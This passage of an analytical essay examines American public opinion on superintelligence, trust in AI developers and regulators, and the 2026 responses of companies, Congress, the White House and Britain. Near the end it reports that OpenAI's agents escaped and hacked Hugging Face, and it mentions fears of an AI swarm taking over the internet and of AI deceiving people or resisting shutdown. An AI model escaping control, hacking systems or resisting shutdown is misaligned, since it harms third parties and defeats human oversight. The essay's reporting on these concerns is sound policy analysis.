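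Companies were the first choice among the 15% of respondents who scored lowest on a test of what AI can already do. Bryson Gillette takes this as a sign that people trust the companies more when they know less. But the test may explain part of the pattern. It gave credit for saying that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down, and people who are suspicious of AI tend to say this whether or not they know it. The score therefore partly measures suspicion, and suspicious people are less willing to leave decisions to the companies. People who use AI often or work in technology were also more open to involving the companies, and they are unlikely to be the least informed.

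### Distrust of developers and of their overseers

Americans have little trust in developers. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had little, and 3% had a lot. In a Gallup survey that year, according to Semafor, 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. When Verasight asked about the regulations AI companies had proposed for themselves, 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public.

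In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 67% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The share who lack confidence in both must therefore be between 26% and 59%. That share is at least 39% among Democrats and at least 14% among Republicans.

AI experts distrust AI companies about as much as the public does, though they are much more hopeful about the technology. Pew Research Center's *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares experts with 5,410 adults surveyed in August 2024. According to Rob Wiblin's interview with Eileen Yam of Pew, 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. But eWeek reports that 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in companies to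 develop and use AI responsibly, almost the same as the public's 59%. Both groups were also more worried about government regulation being too lax than too strict. Distrust of developers is therefore not just a result of ignorance or of disliking AI.

This makes it difficult to hold developers to account. The usual remedy for a company that people do not trust is a regulator, but many people do not trust the regulator either, and they would think it worse to let the company regulate itself.

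Although 67% of Americans doubt the federal government's ability to regulate AI, 80% support letting it block risky systems. These views are easier to reconcile if people distrust the government because they expect it to do too little, since they can doubt that a regulator will do its job and still want it to have the power. People who tell Pew that they lack confidence in the government may expect officials to ruin a promising industry, or they may expect them to give in to its lobbyists. The second view seems to be more common. Annenberg found in the summer of 2026 that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much.

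Confidence in the government also depends on who runs it. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats who lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%. Among Republicans, it fell from 70% to 61%. A regulator that answered directly to the president might gain one party's trust and lose the other's when the presidency changed parties. The wording of the question also matters. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports a survey that asked about trust in "the U.S." instead of the U.S. government. Opinion was almost even, with 44% expressing at least some trust and 47% little or none.

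Independent experts are the obvious alternative. In the Future of Life Institute survey, respondents trusted university researchers most for guidance on AI safety, though about one in five trusted nobody. But experts paid by developers have a reason to please them, and people who distrust the government may come to distrust any experts it appoints. Experts also can't stop a release, even if their report is damning, because only a public authority can make a developer obey.

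Dividing oversight among several institutions could reduce how much people need to trust any one of them. Scientists could run the tests and publish the results, a regulator could block a system that failed, and courts could make a developer pay damages if the others missed something. A developer would then have to mislead or influence all of them to escape responsibility. Majorities support each part when pollsters ask about it separately, but the pollsters did not ask whether people would trust the whole arrangement.

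## Do people who think superintelligence is possible demand more of developers?

It would be natural for people who expect superintelligence to want tighter limits on the companies trying to build it. Some surveys point that way, but most of the evidence concerns people who know more about AI or fear it more, which is not the same as believing that superintelligence is possible. There are at least three ways in which belief and demands could be related:

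- The danger hypothesis is that people who think superintelligence is possible take its risks more seriously, and so demand more.
- The resignation hypothesis is that people who think it is inevitable see no point in making demands, and so demand less.
- The distrust hypothesis is that people make demands because they distrust the companies, whether or not they expect superintelligence.

More than one of these hypotheses may be true. If fear led some believers to demand more and resignation led others to demand less, the two effects could cancel out. A survey would then show no link between belief and demands, which the distrust hypothesis also predicts.

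*When Will AI Transform Society?* raises the possibility that if the public thinks advanced AI is unlikely, it will let governments invest too little in long-term safety. That worry makes sense if the danger hypothesis is right. But if people's demands rest on distrust, those who doubt that advanced AI is likely will press for safety measures too.

### Knowledge of AI and opposition

The Future of Life Institute's survey included a test of respondents' knowledge of what AI could already do. Bryson Gillette divided the respondents into high scorers (12 to 16 correct answers, 24% of the sample), moderate scorers (8 to 11, 61%) and low scorers (7 or fewer, 15%).

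| View of superhuman AI | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will build it | 77% | 66% | 54% |
| Technical limits or governments will prevent it | 15% | 24% | 31% |
| Possible extinction is a good reason not to develop it | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Solving major scientific challenges is a good reason to develop it | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| Nobody should develop it, or only once it is confirmed safe | 72% | 64% | 49% |
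| Companies should develop it through normal business or as fast as possible | 13% | 15% | 23% |

The Future of Life Institute concludes that people who know more about AI "demand tighter safeguards". The figures also appear to support the danger hypothesis, since the group most likely to expect superhuman AI was also the most opposed to it. They are evidence against an extreme form of the resignation hypothesis, because at least 49% of high scorers expected superhuman AI and still opposed building it under present conditions. But people can expect something without thinking it inevitable, and some of these high scorers may have thought that governments could stop the developers but wouldn't.

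A bigger difficulty is that the table sorts people by knowledge, not by belief. If people who expected superhuman AI were as likely to oppose it as everyone else within each of the three knowledge groups, 64% of those who expected it in the whole sample would oppose it, compared with 62% of everyone else. The table is therefore compatible with almost no link between belief and opposition. The pollster could check for a link by directly comparing people who expect superhuman AI with those who don't.

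High and low scorers also differed in other ways. Nearly half of the high scorers (47%) were 55 or older, and older people were more opposed to superhuman AI. On average, low scorers were 8 points less likely than high scorers to accept each of the six benefits as a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 25 points less likely to accept each of the six risks as a good reason not to. If low scorers were less interested in the questions, that could explain some of the gap on risks, but probably not most of it.

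### Worry in the knowledge score

The test gave people credit for saying that AI can deceive humans and resist shutdown, so the score partly measures suspicion of AI. Some of the link between the score and worry about extinction therefore comes from the test's design.

Suppose 200 people take a similar test of 16 questions. They all know the answers to exactly 11 of the 14 ordinary questions. None of them knows the answers to the other two, which are about whether AI can deceive people and whether it can resist shutdown, so they guess based on their feelings. Of the 100 who are worried about AI, 80 guess that it can do both and 20 that it can do neither. Of the 100 who are not worried, 30 guess both and 70 guess neither.

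| | Score of 13 (high) | Score of 11 (moderate) |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 80 | 20 |
| Not worried | 30 | 70 |
| Share who are worried | 73% | 22% |

All 200 people know the same amount about AI. A pollster would still find that 73% of high scorers but only 22% of moderate scorers were worried, and might wrongly conclude that learning about AI makes people worry.

The effect in the real survey must be smaller, because people did differ in what they knew. Without the two questions, every high scorer still got at least 10 of the remaining 14 right, and no low scorer got more than 7. But fewer than half of respondents answered either question correctly, so these two did a lot to determine which group people near the boundaries fell into. Bryson Gillette could find out how much they matter by recalculating the scores without them.

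Removing the two questions would still not show that knowledge causes opposition, because worried people may read more about AI and so learn more. Among high scorers, 59% often thought about AI's long-term impact.

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested knowledge differently and found, in contrast, that people who knew more about AI were less afraid of it. They gave 1,000 people a 17-question test and asked whether they feared, for example, that AI would turn against humans or make them obsolete. Each extra correct answer went with 0.09 points less fear on a seven-point scale, or nearly half a point for five more correct answers. Those who knew more also thought AI was more capable, so seeing AI as more capable does not always mean fearing it more.

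Low scorers in that study were more afraid of AI but also more willing to use it. Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. People who did not understand AI were more likely to agree that it seemed "supernatural", and they felt more awe at it. Awe may also help explain why low scorers in the Future of Life Institute survey were more willing to leave decisions to the companies.

That willingness is probably not just a product of the flawed score. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, China and India. The survey's knowledge test had only three questions, one of which was to pick out Anthropic as an AI company. People who got all three right more strongly preferred rules written by governments to rules written by technology firms. They also supported regulation slightly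 more, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. But when they had to choose between regulations that put safety first and ones that put innovation first, they preferred safety about as much as other people did.

The pattern differs again for self-reported knowledge. In the Future of Life Institute survey, 59% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge expected superhuman AI, compared with 70% of those who claimed only a basic understanding. Among the self-described experts, 46% supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, as did 52% of people who worked in AI or machine learning and 39% of low scorers. Support was therefore highest among people who claimed to know a lot and those who scored low, and some respondents may have been in both groups. AI workers also have a financial reason to dislike limits.

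### Danger and distrust

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues compared the danger and distrust hypotheses more directly in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), using answers from 1,099 Americans in the 2023 AIMS survey. They measured perceived danger by averaging agreement with four statements, including one that AI is likely to cause human extinction. They measured trust in AI companies by combining answers to three questions, including whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits. They calculated how well each attitude predicted support for slowing AI down and for a set of bans, including one on AI smarter than humans.

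The table gives standardised coefficients. A coefficient of −0.27 means that when trust in companies was one standard deviation higher, support for the policy was 0.27 standard deviations lower, among people who were alike on the other things the researchers measured.

| Attitude | Slowing AI down | Bans on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies, ignoring perceived danger | −0.27 | −0.11 |
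| Trust in AI companies, allowing for perceived danger | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Perceived danger | 0.49 | 0.59 |

People who distrusted the companies were more likely to support both policies, but this was largely because they also saw more danger. Among people who saw the same amount of danger, trust did not predict support for bans. Perceived danger was a strong predictor, and each extra point on the seven-point danger scale was associated with about 0.6 points more support.

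Lundgren and Tallberg found much the same in their seven countries two years later. People who saw AI mainly as a risk to society supported regulation by 0.63 points more than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity, while trust in technology firms made no significant difference. People who trusted the firms had a weaker preference for government to write the rules, but they still slightly preferred it.

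These results count against the simplest form of the distrust hypothesis, but distrust may still be important. If people think AI is dangerous because they expect its makers to be reckless, then comparing people who see equal danger hides part of distrust's effect. Similarly, a family that distrusts a careless airline fears a crash and therefore refuses to fly with it. Both surveys measured all the attitudes at once, so they cannot show which came first. A general dislike of AI could also lead people to agree both that it is dangerous and that governments should ban it.

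The results also don't confirm the whole danger hypothesis, which is that believing superintelligence is possible makes people see more danger, and that seeing more danger makes them demand more of developers. Both surveys support the second part, but they provide little evidence about the first, because someone can rate AI as dangerous while thinking only of scams, surveillance and lost jobs.

### Telling people that advanced AI is near

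An experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closer to testing the first step. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), they surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts predicted AI would become able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The predicted year was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A fourth group read no forecast.

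The 2026 group did not demand the most, which is evidence against the idea that people demand more when they think powerful AI is close. When the researchers combined the three groups, reading any forecast made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment but did not change their support for limiting automation, paying for retraining or introducing a universal basic income. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) adds that other researchers have also often found that making a risk feel closer does not necessarily increase support for policies against it.

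Of the individual forecasts, only the one for 2060 significantly raised worry about losing a job. The researchers suggest that people may have found it more credible than a forecast for 2026. The experiment is limited as a test of the danger hypothesis because the forecasts hardly changed people's expectations of when automation would happen, so there was little reason to expect their other views to change. It also dealt with jobs, and supporting a basic income doesn't involve demanding anything of developers.

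Resignation could explain why people worried more without wanting new policies, but so could doubts about whether the policies would work. Resignation may also affect what people do more than what they tell pollsters. Someone who thinks companies will never stop can still easily tell a pollster that they should. Writing to a politician or changing one's vote takes effort, and people who feel powerless, as most respondents in the British survey by Cave and colleagues did, have less reason to make it.

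The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues in *From catastrophic to concrete* that warnings about extinction have not led to sustained public campaigning. Its explanations include people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty in grasping exponential growth and the warnings' lack of connection to their own lives, none of which is resignation. People would stay out of campaigns whether they had never pictured the danger or had pictured it and given up.

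### Does superintelligence distract people from present harms?

Some critics think that belief in superintelligence changes what people demand as well as how much. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that attention to AGI and superintelligence distracts from harms AI is already causing. They wrote the paper for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates algorithmic discrimination, the working conditions of people who train AI and the effects of data centres on their neighbours. *Nature* had made a similar complaint in an earlier editorial, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and is discussed in *Big bang, low bar*.

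Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously, but object to reasoning that always gives priority to preventing extinction. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, then reducing its probability by one percentage point saves 10 billion lives on average, more than everyone alive today. By this reasoning, preventing extinction outweighs any present injustice, even though the probability is a guess. Like O'Sullivan, they also object to treating AGI as inevitable, because people then stop discussing whether they want it. This is close to the resignation hypothesis, except that here resignation reduces only the demand not to build the machine.

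*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested whether warnings about extinction have this effect on individuals. The 10,800 participants were recruited through Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

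Participants then rated various harms. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who had read about existential threats than in the control group. "Capability" means whether AI would or could cause the harm.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| Capability for immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (n.s.) |
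| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 (n.s.) | +0.07 (n.s.) |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happened (1–10) | – | −0.42 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |

Results marked "n.s." were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three or four would appear significant by chance even if all of them were false.

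The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harm. The only result that supports the critics is from May, when concern about immediate harm fell by 0.42 points, just short of significance (adjusted *p* = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). In June, when there were more participants and each rated more statements, the difference was small and in the other direction. The fall in May was therefore probably due to chance, though a small effect remains possible.

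In the June experiment, participants also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This held even for the group that had just read about existential threats. Few of them can have been reasoning as Loi and colleagues describe, with extinction outweighing everything else.

However, five headlines are very few compared with years of news, and participants answered soon after reading them. People can also rate themselves as very concerned about everything, whereas a parliament has limited time and a foundation has limited money. AlgorithmWatch mainly criticizes these institutions, pointing out, for instance, that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals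 but leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

The size of a grant doesn't prove that it distracts from present harms either, since the funder might not otherwise have spent the money on them. Some demands also address both present harms and the risks of superintelligence. For example, an independent tester with access to a company's models could look for racial bias and for attempts to escape control.

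### How to tell the hypotheses apart

A better survey would separately ask the same people whether superintelligence is possible, whether anyone could stop it, how dangerous it would be, how much they trust the companies, and what they want the companies to do. The three hypotheses predict different results.

| Comparison | Danger | Resignation | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who think superintelligence is possible and people who don't, with equal trust in companies | Believers demand more | Depends on how many believers think it is inevitable | No difference |
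| Believers who think nobody can stop it and believers who think governments could | No difference | Those who think nobody can stop it demand less | No difference |
| People who distrust the companies and people who trust them, with equal belief in superintelligence | No difference | No difference | The distrustful demand more |

The last comparison should not control for perceived danger, because distrust may have its effect by making the technology seem more dangerous. The survey should also include a task that takes effort, such as writing to a member of Congress, since resignation may show up only there.

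An experiment could then test cause and effect. Researchers could randomly assign participants to read one of three texts. The first would describe recent progress in AI, which should raise belief that superintelligence is possible. The second would describe how countries banned human reproductive cloning, which should make superintelligence seem less inevitable. The third would state that a public laboratory rather than a company would build superintelligence. The researchers would have to check that each text changed the belief it was meant to change, because the forecasts in Menon and Zhang's experiment mostly failed to do so.

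Real events can change beliefs more than a paragraph in a survey can. A pollster who asked a panel about superintelligence before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 could now question the same people again. If those who had come to think superintelligence is possible also wanted stricter rules than before, and their trust in the companies had not changed, that would be good evidence for the danger hypothesis.

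## How have developers and governments responded to public concern?

In the autumn of 2026 the leading developers called for slower progress, and members of Congress proposed strong new laws. Most of the developers gave accidents and the speed of progress as their reasons, not public opinion. A year earlier, campaigners had gone further and asked for a ban on building superintelligence that would last until the public agreed to lift it.

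### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it. The first signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Prince Harry (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

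Because the conditions are separate, a machine that every scientist considered safe would still be illegal if the public did not want it. This public veto is close to the argument from consent, but some supporters played it down. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, described it as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures, a description that covers only the first condition.

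The organisers thought the public had already used that veto. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, said that developers had never asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable, but that the institute had. The institute had surveyed 2,000 people, all of them American. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone who did not favour unregulated development, although 16% of the same respondents wanted companies to build superhuman AI through normal business or faster.

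The Statement does not define "strong", "public" or "buy-in". According to its preamble, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, it is meant to create common knowledge that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A vague sentence suits that purpose because more people can sign it, but a law would have to be more exact.

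### What public buy-in could mean

A poll would be the cheapest way to measure buy-in. In the institute's survey, 34% said developers should wait until superhuman AI was confirmed to be safe. If scientists confirmed this and all of these respondents were satisfied, support would rise from 16% to 50%. It would reach 66% if respondents with ambiguous views also became supporters, while the 30% who said "never" would still be opposed. Whether this counted as "strong" buy-in would depend on whether the threshold was half, two thirds or three quarters.

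Wording can also move poll results by 20 points, so whoever wrote the question could strongly influence the outcome. A developer could keep commissioning polls until one was favourable. If the public later turned against the superintelligence, it might be too late to get rid of it.

A referendum would put one official question to voters on a fixed date, after they had time to hear the arguments. But the United States has no procedure for a national referendum, and an American vote would leave out people in other countries who face the risk. Campaign groups would also struggle to match the developers' money. Anthropic alone raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. A vote of 51% to 49% would win most referendums, but few people would call it strong agreement.

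Legislators can question experts, write detailed conditions and make companies obey them, but people elect them for many reasons at once. Since only 6% of voters in one poll named AI among their top two issues, a senator could vote to allow superintelligence against most constituents' wishes and probably keep the seat. Legislatures are also slow. The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen comparing the Senate to a glacier beside a rushing stream of AI risks. Slowness would matter less under the Statement, because the ban would stay in place until legislators acted.

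In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Members of such assemblies usually study and discuss a question before deciding, which would answer the complaint that people in polls have hardly thought about superintelligence. But if the assembly were independent of every government, no government would have to enforce its decision. It might be more workable for legislatures to promise in advance not to lift a ban unless an assembly agreed.

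### The developers' promises

The Statement had little visible effect at first. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that the companies were still racing to build superintelligence. The White House openly dismissed such fears, and its AI adviser, David Sacks, had just accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering".

Developers began calling for a slowdown in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

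#### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human values and intentions). He would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

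Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a year with six idle weeks would still bring as much progress as about 92 weeks at the old pace, so people who think AI is moving too fast would hardly notice the difference.

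Amodei gave safety as his reason, not public opinion. In September he had written that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that slower progress would leave more time for public debate, but he presented the extra time as an added benefit.

Nobody outside Anthropic can enforce or verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. The company's share prospectus, filed in October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something, but it alone decides when the delay ends.

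*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would give outsiders more power. It would require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators who work inside each company. It would also limit the use of AI to improve AI, and block the training or release of models whose abilities had outgrown their safeguards. States could still pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable when they failed to take reasonable care. The proposal would meet several of the public's main demands, but it would not satisfy people who want development to stop, which Amodei calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

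How much power outsiders would have depends on the details of these proposals. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of them but doubts they would be effective, because a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but according to thezvi, neither has fully provided it, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

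#### OpenAI's limits

In OpenAI's proposal, which came out the same day, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future, as quoted in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

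In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become. Of the three developers' statements, this gives the public the largest role, at least in principle. Altman did not explain how society would decide, or what would happen if it decided that AI should be no smarter than people. Polls suggest that many Americans would choose that for now.

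The proposed measure would make a public decision harder. OpenAI wants to base the limits mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next in a passage, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model might give each correct word a probability of 1/2 and score 2. Voters cannot learn from either number whether the model is smarter than a person or able to escape control. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores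 are hard to compare between companies and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

The 2026 proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. OpenAI was more definite in its 2023 *Governance of superintelligence*, which expected that the world would eventually need an international authority, like the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict their use. Such an authority would give outsiders real power, whereas the 2026 proposal so far relies on developers agreeing among themselves.

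#### Wang's warning

Alexandr Wang called for the industry to stop treating superintelligence as inevitable. His reason was that such machines might, for example, improve themselves beyond human control. He made no specific promise, so outsiders had nothing to enforce. According to Common Dreams, the statistician Will Fithian objected that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should step in.

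Wang's denial of inevitability could still matter, because someone in charge of building superintelligence might persuade people whom campaigners cannot. Two thirds of Americans in the Future of Life Institute survey expected developers to build superhuman AI, and people who think nobody can stop it have less reason to try. Researchers at the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how people talk about public issues, argue in The Contrarian that calling AI unstoppable turns attention away from solutions.

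### The governments' responses

Within two days, President Trump rejected the developers' call for a slowdown. He wrote that the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world was a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He has also argued that a slowdown would give China an advantage. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI.

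Two weeks later Trump signed an agreement with six technology executives, including Amodei, Brockman and Mark Zuckerberg. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers, in which each company would monitor its own models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. This resembles the independent testing that most people want, but Trump called the accord only "morally binding", and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that it has no legal force. The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

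On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. If people come to think of a chatbot as superintelligence, their answers to poll questions about banning superintelligence will be much harder to interpret.

#### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most capable AI models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Each would create a Commerce Department regulator to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Another bill, from Sanders and Casar, goes further.

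| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harm and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |
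| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced AI until federal rules exist |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what most people have asked for, since it combines outside tests, the power to block a model, liability and a way to slow development. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and some developers expect to be close to superintelligence by then. The MONITOR Act would meet the demand for proof of safety before release, but a company could still build a dangerous model and use it internally. The FRONTIER Act would do more to satisfy people who want outside checks than people who want strict standards.

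About two thirds of Americans favour making superintelligence illegal until it is safe, but none of these three proposals would do that. The Sanders and Casar bill would forbid superintelligence even once it is safe. The bill may also cover more than its supporters realise. According to WLRN, a summary of the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive abilities, which would include AGI. None of the four proposals seems to provide for a public vote.

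Congress has passed none of them. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), eleven other AI bills cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September.

The Federal Trade Commission could act under existing consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the commission demanded documents from both companies in an investigation of possible violations. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). This is the only response so far in which an outside body is using legal power over the developers. The commission can investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so it could expose a false safety claim, but it could not stop a company from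 building superintelligence if the company did so openly and described the dangers honestly.

#### Britain

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sets out a plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

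It would answer two complaints about the American proposals by reaching beyond one country and including accidents as well as test results. But Burnham has proposed principles rather than a body that could enforce them. He also wants international agreement before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Slow talks could therefore delay the law as well as the agreement.

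### Did public concern cause any of this?

Public concern probably made these responses easier, but it does not explain their timing. General concern about AI barely changed between 2023 and 2026, and most Americans already opposed building superintelligence when the White House dismissed such worries in 2025. Some polls found a rise in negative views during 2026, but public opinion changed much less than developers' and politicians' statements did.

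Incidents explain more of the timing of these responses. Amodei gave two reasons for the September essay. One was that OpenAI's agents had escaped and hacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. The other was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to improve security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Two members of Congress also cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced a bill on AI agents.

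Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the November delay, so incidents are not the whole explanation. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic had also called in June for a government agency that could block dangerous models. At the time, Amodei based his argument on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview.

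Staff influenced developers more directly than the public did. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. Amodei's September essay used their phrase in its title and linked to their statement. Developers need researchers, who are scarce and can resign or join a rival, and Amodei writes that companies copy safety practices that attract recruits. The staff warnings that influenced the companies also alarmed the public, and probably caused some of the concern in the September polls.

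Commercial interest is harder to judge. Anthropic listed its shares 11 days before announcing the delay, and the price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway. A delay can also make a company lose its lead, and Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures might reduce revenue. A wish to look responsible may better explain why Amodei publicised the delay than why Anthropic delayed. OpenAI has an obvious commercial reason to want common standards, since they would stop less careful rivals from overtaking it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some readers took Amodei's first essay for a marketing ploy, but takes its worries at face value because the message has flaws even if Amodei is sincere. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on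 superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that both companies kept releasing advanced models that autumn.

The subjects of the developers' autumn promises also suggest that public opinion was not the main cause. Americans are about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. But the promises were almost entirely about control, the issue the developers' own researchers had been warning about. A company mainly trying to calm the public would probably have said much more about jobs.

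Elections give politicians a stronger reason than developers to follow public opinion. The November midterms gave Democrats a majority in Congress, and two of the three major proposals appeared within about a month. The drafts had also become less favourable to the industry. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a June draft that would have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years. Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, objected. By December none of the three proposals overrode stronger state laws, a shift that Hashim and colleagues call remarkable. Organised groups and state politicians were probably the main cause of this shift, but they would have had a harder time if voters had been content to leave AI to the companies.
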